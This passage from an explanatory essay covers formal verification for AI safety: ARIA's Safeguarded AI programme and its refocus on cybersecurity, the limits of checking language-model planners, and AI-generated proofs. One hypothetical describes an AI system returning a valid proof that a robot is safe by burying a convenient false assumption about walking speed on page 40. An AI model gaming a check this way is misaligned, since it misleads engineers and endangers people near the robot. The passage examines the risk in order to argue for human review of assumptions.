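ARIA, a British research funding agency, is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple led it until Ammann took over. In 2024 the plan was to show that advanced AI could be economically useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers.

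By May 2026 the plan had changed. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general tools for modelling and proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* also reports that the agency dropped a planned second funding call for applications that combine software with physical machinery and will concentrate on cybersecurity instead. Projects from the first call continue.

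This is disappointing for robotics, but it isn't evidence that proofs about physical systems have failed. ARIA's stated reason is that AI advanced faster than it expected, which made cybersecurity more urgent. Software is also better suited to proof, because a program's behaviour follows from its code much more closely than a robot's does from its design, and a robot has parts that wear out, such as brake pads.

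Dantas and colleagues surveyed planners based on language models and found that only run-time monitoring, which looks just one or a few steps ahead, had demonstrated use in production. They found no method that could, all at once, avoid false assurances, recognise every safe plan, handle large problems, capture the intended meaning and still let the agent do useful work. Because of undecidability, no method can both avoid all false assurances and recognise every safe plan for planners in general. Capturing the intended meaning would still be difficult for a planner simple enough to check.

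### When AI writes the proofs

AI could make proofs much less work. Mitsch and colleagues had to supply the main idea of their proof themselves, and Jilk considered manual proofs of an agent very burdensome, partly because developers have to repeat them after every change to its code. ARIA now wants large groups of AI agents to do this work. The agents can use any search method, because a small, trusted program checks the resulting proof. An AI system could likewise propose a control barrier function for a new arm, and the checker would reject the proof if the function were wrong, so the error would not make the robot unsafe.

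Faster proofs wouldn't make the assumptions true, because the time a proof takes doesn't affect how often hardware fails or people rush towards robots.

Proofs that take less work to produce could make bad assumptions easier to miss. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to prove that the example robot is safe at a gap of 0.70 m. The claim is false for people who walk at 1.6 m/s, but true if nobody exceeds 0.5 m/s. If the AI system can choose the assumptions, it can return a valid proof with the 0.5 m/s limit stated on page 40. The robot would then still be moving at 0.64 m/s when it collided with a person walking at 1.6 m/s. A proof checker would accept the proof because it checks only whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions, so someone has to read the assumptions themselves.

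Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully. ARIA (2026) likewise describes formal methods as proving that "a system's behaviour is confined to its specification".

AI-written proofs could still help indirectly with the model and the rule. If proofs are easy to produce, designers can use more realistic models, such as one that includes the steady pressure on a trapped hand as well as the energy of the impact. They can also use the same tools to look for gaps in a rule, by asking for plans that the rule permits and reading through them. A reader would probably notice the danger in a plan that leaves the laundry on the third step, but would miss the danger in a plan that hands a child a metal bowl unless they realized the child might put it in the microwave.
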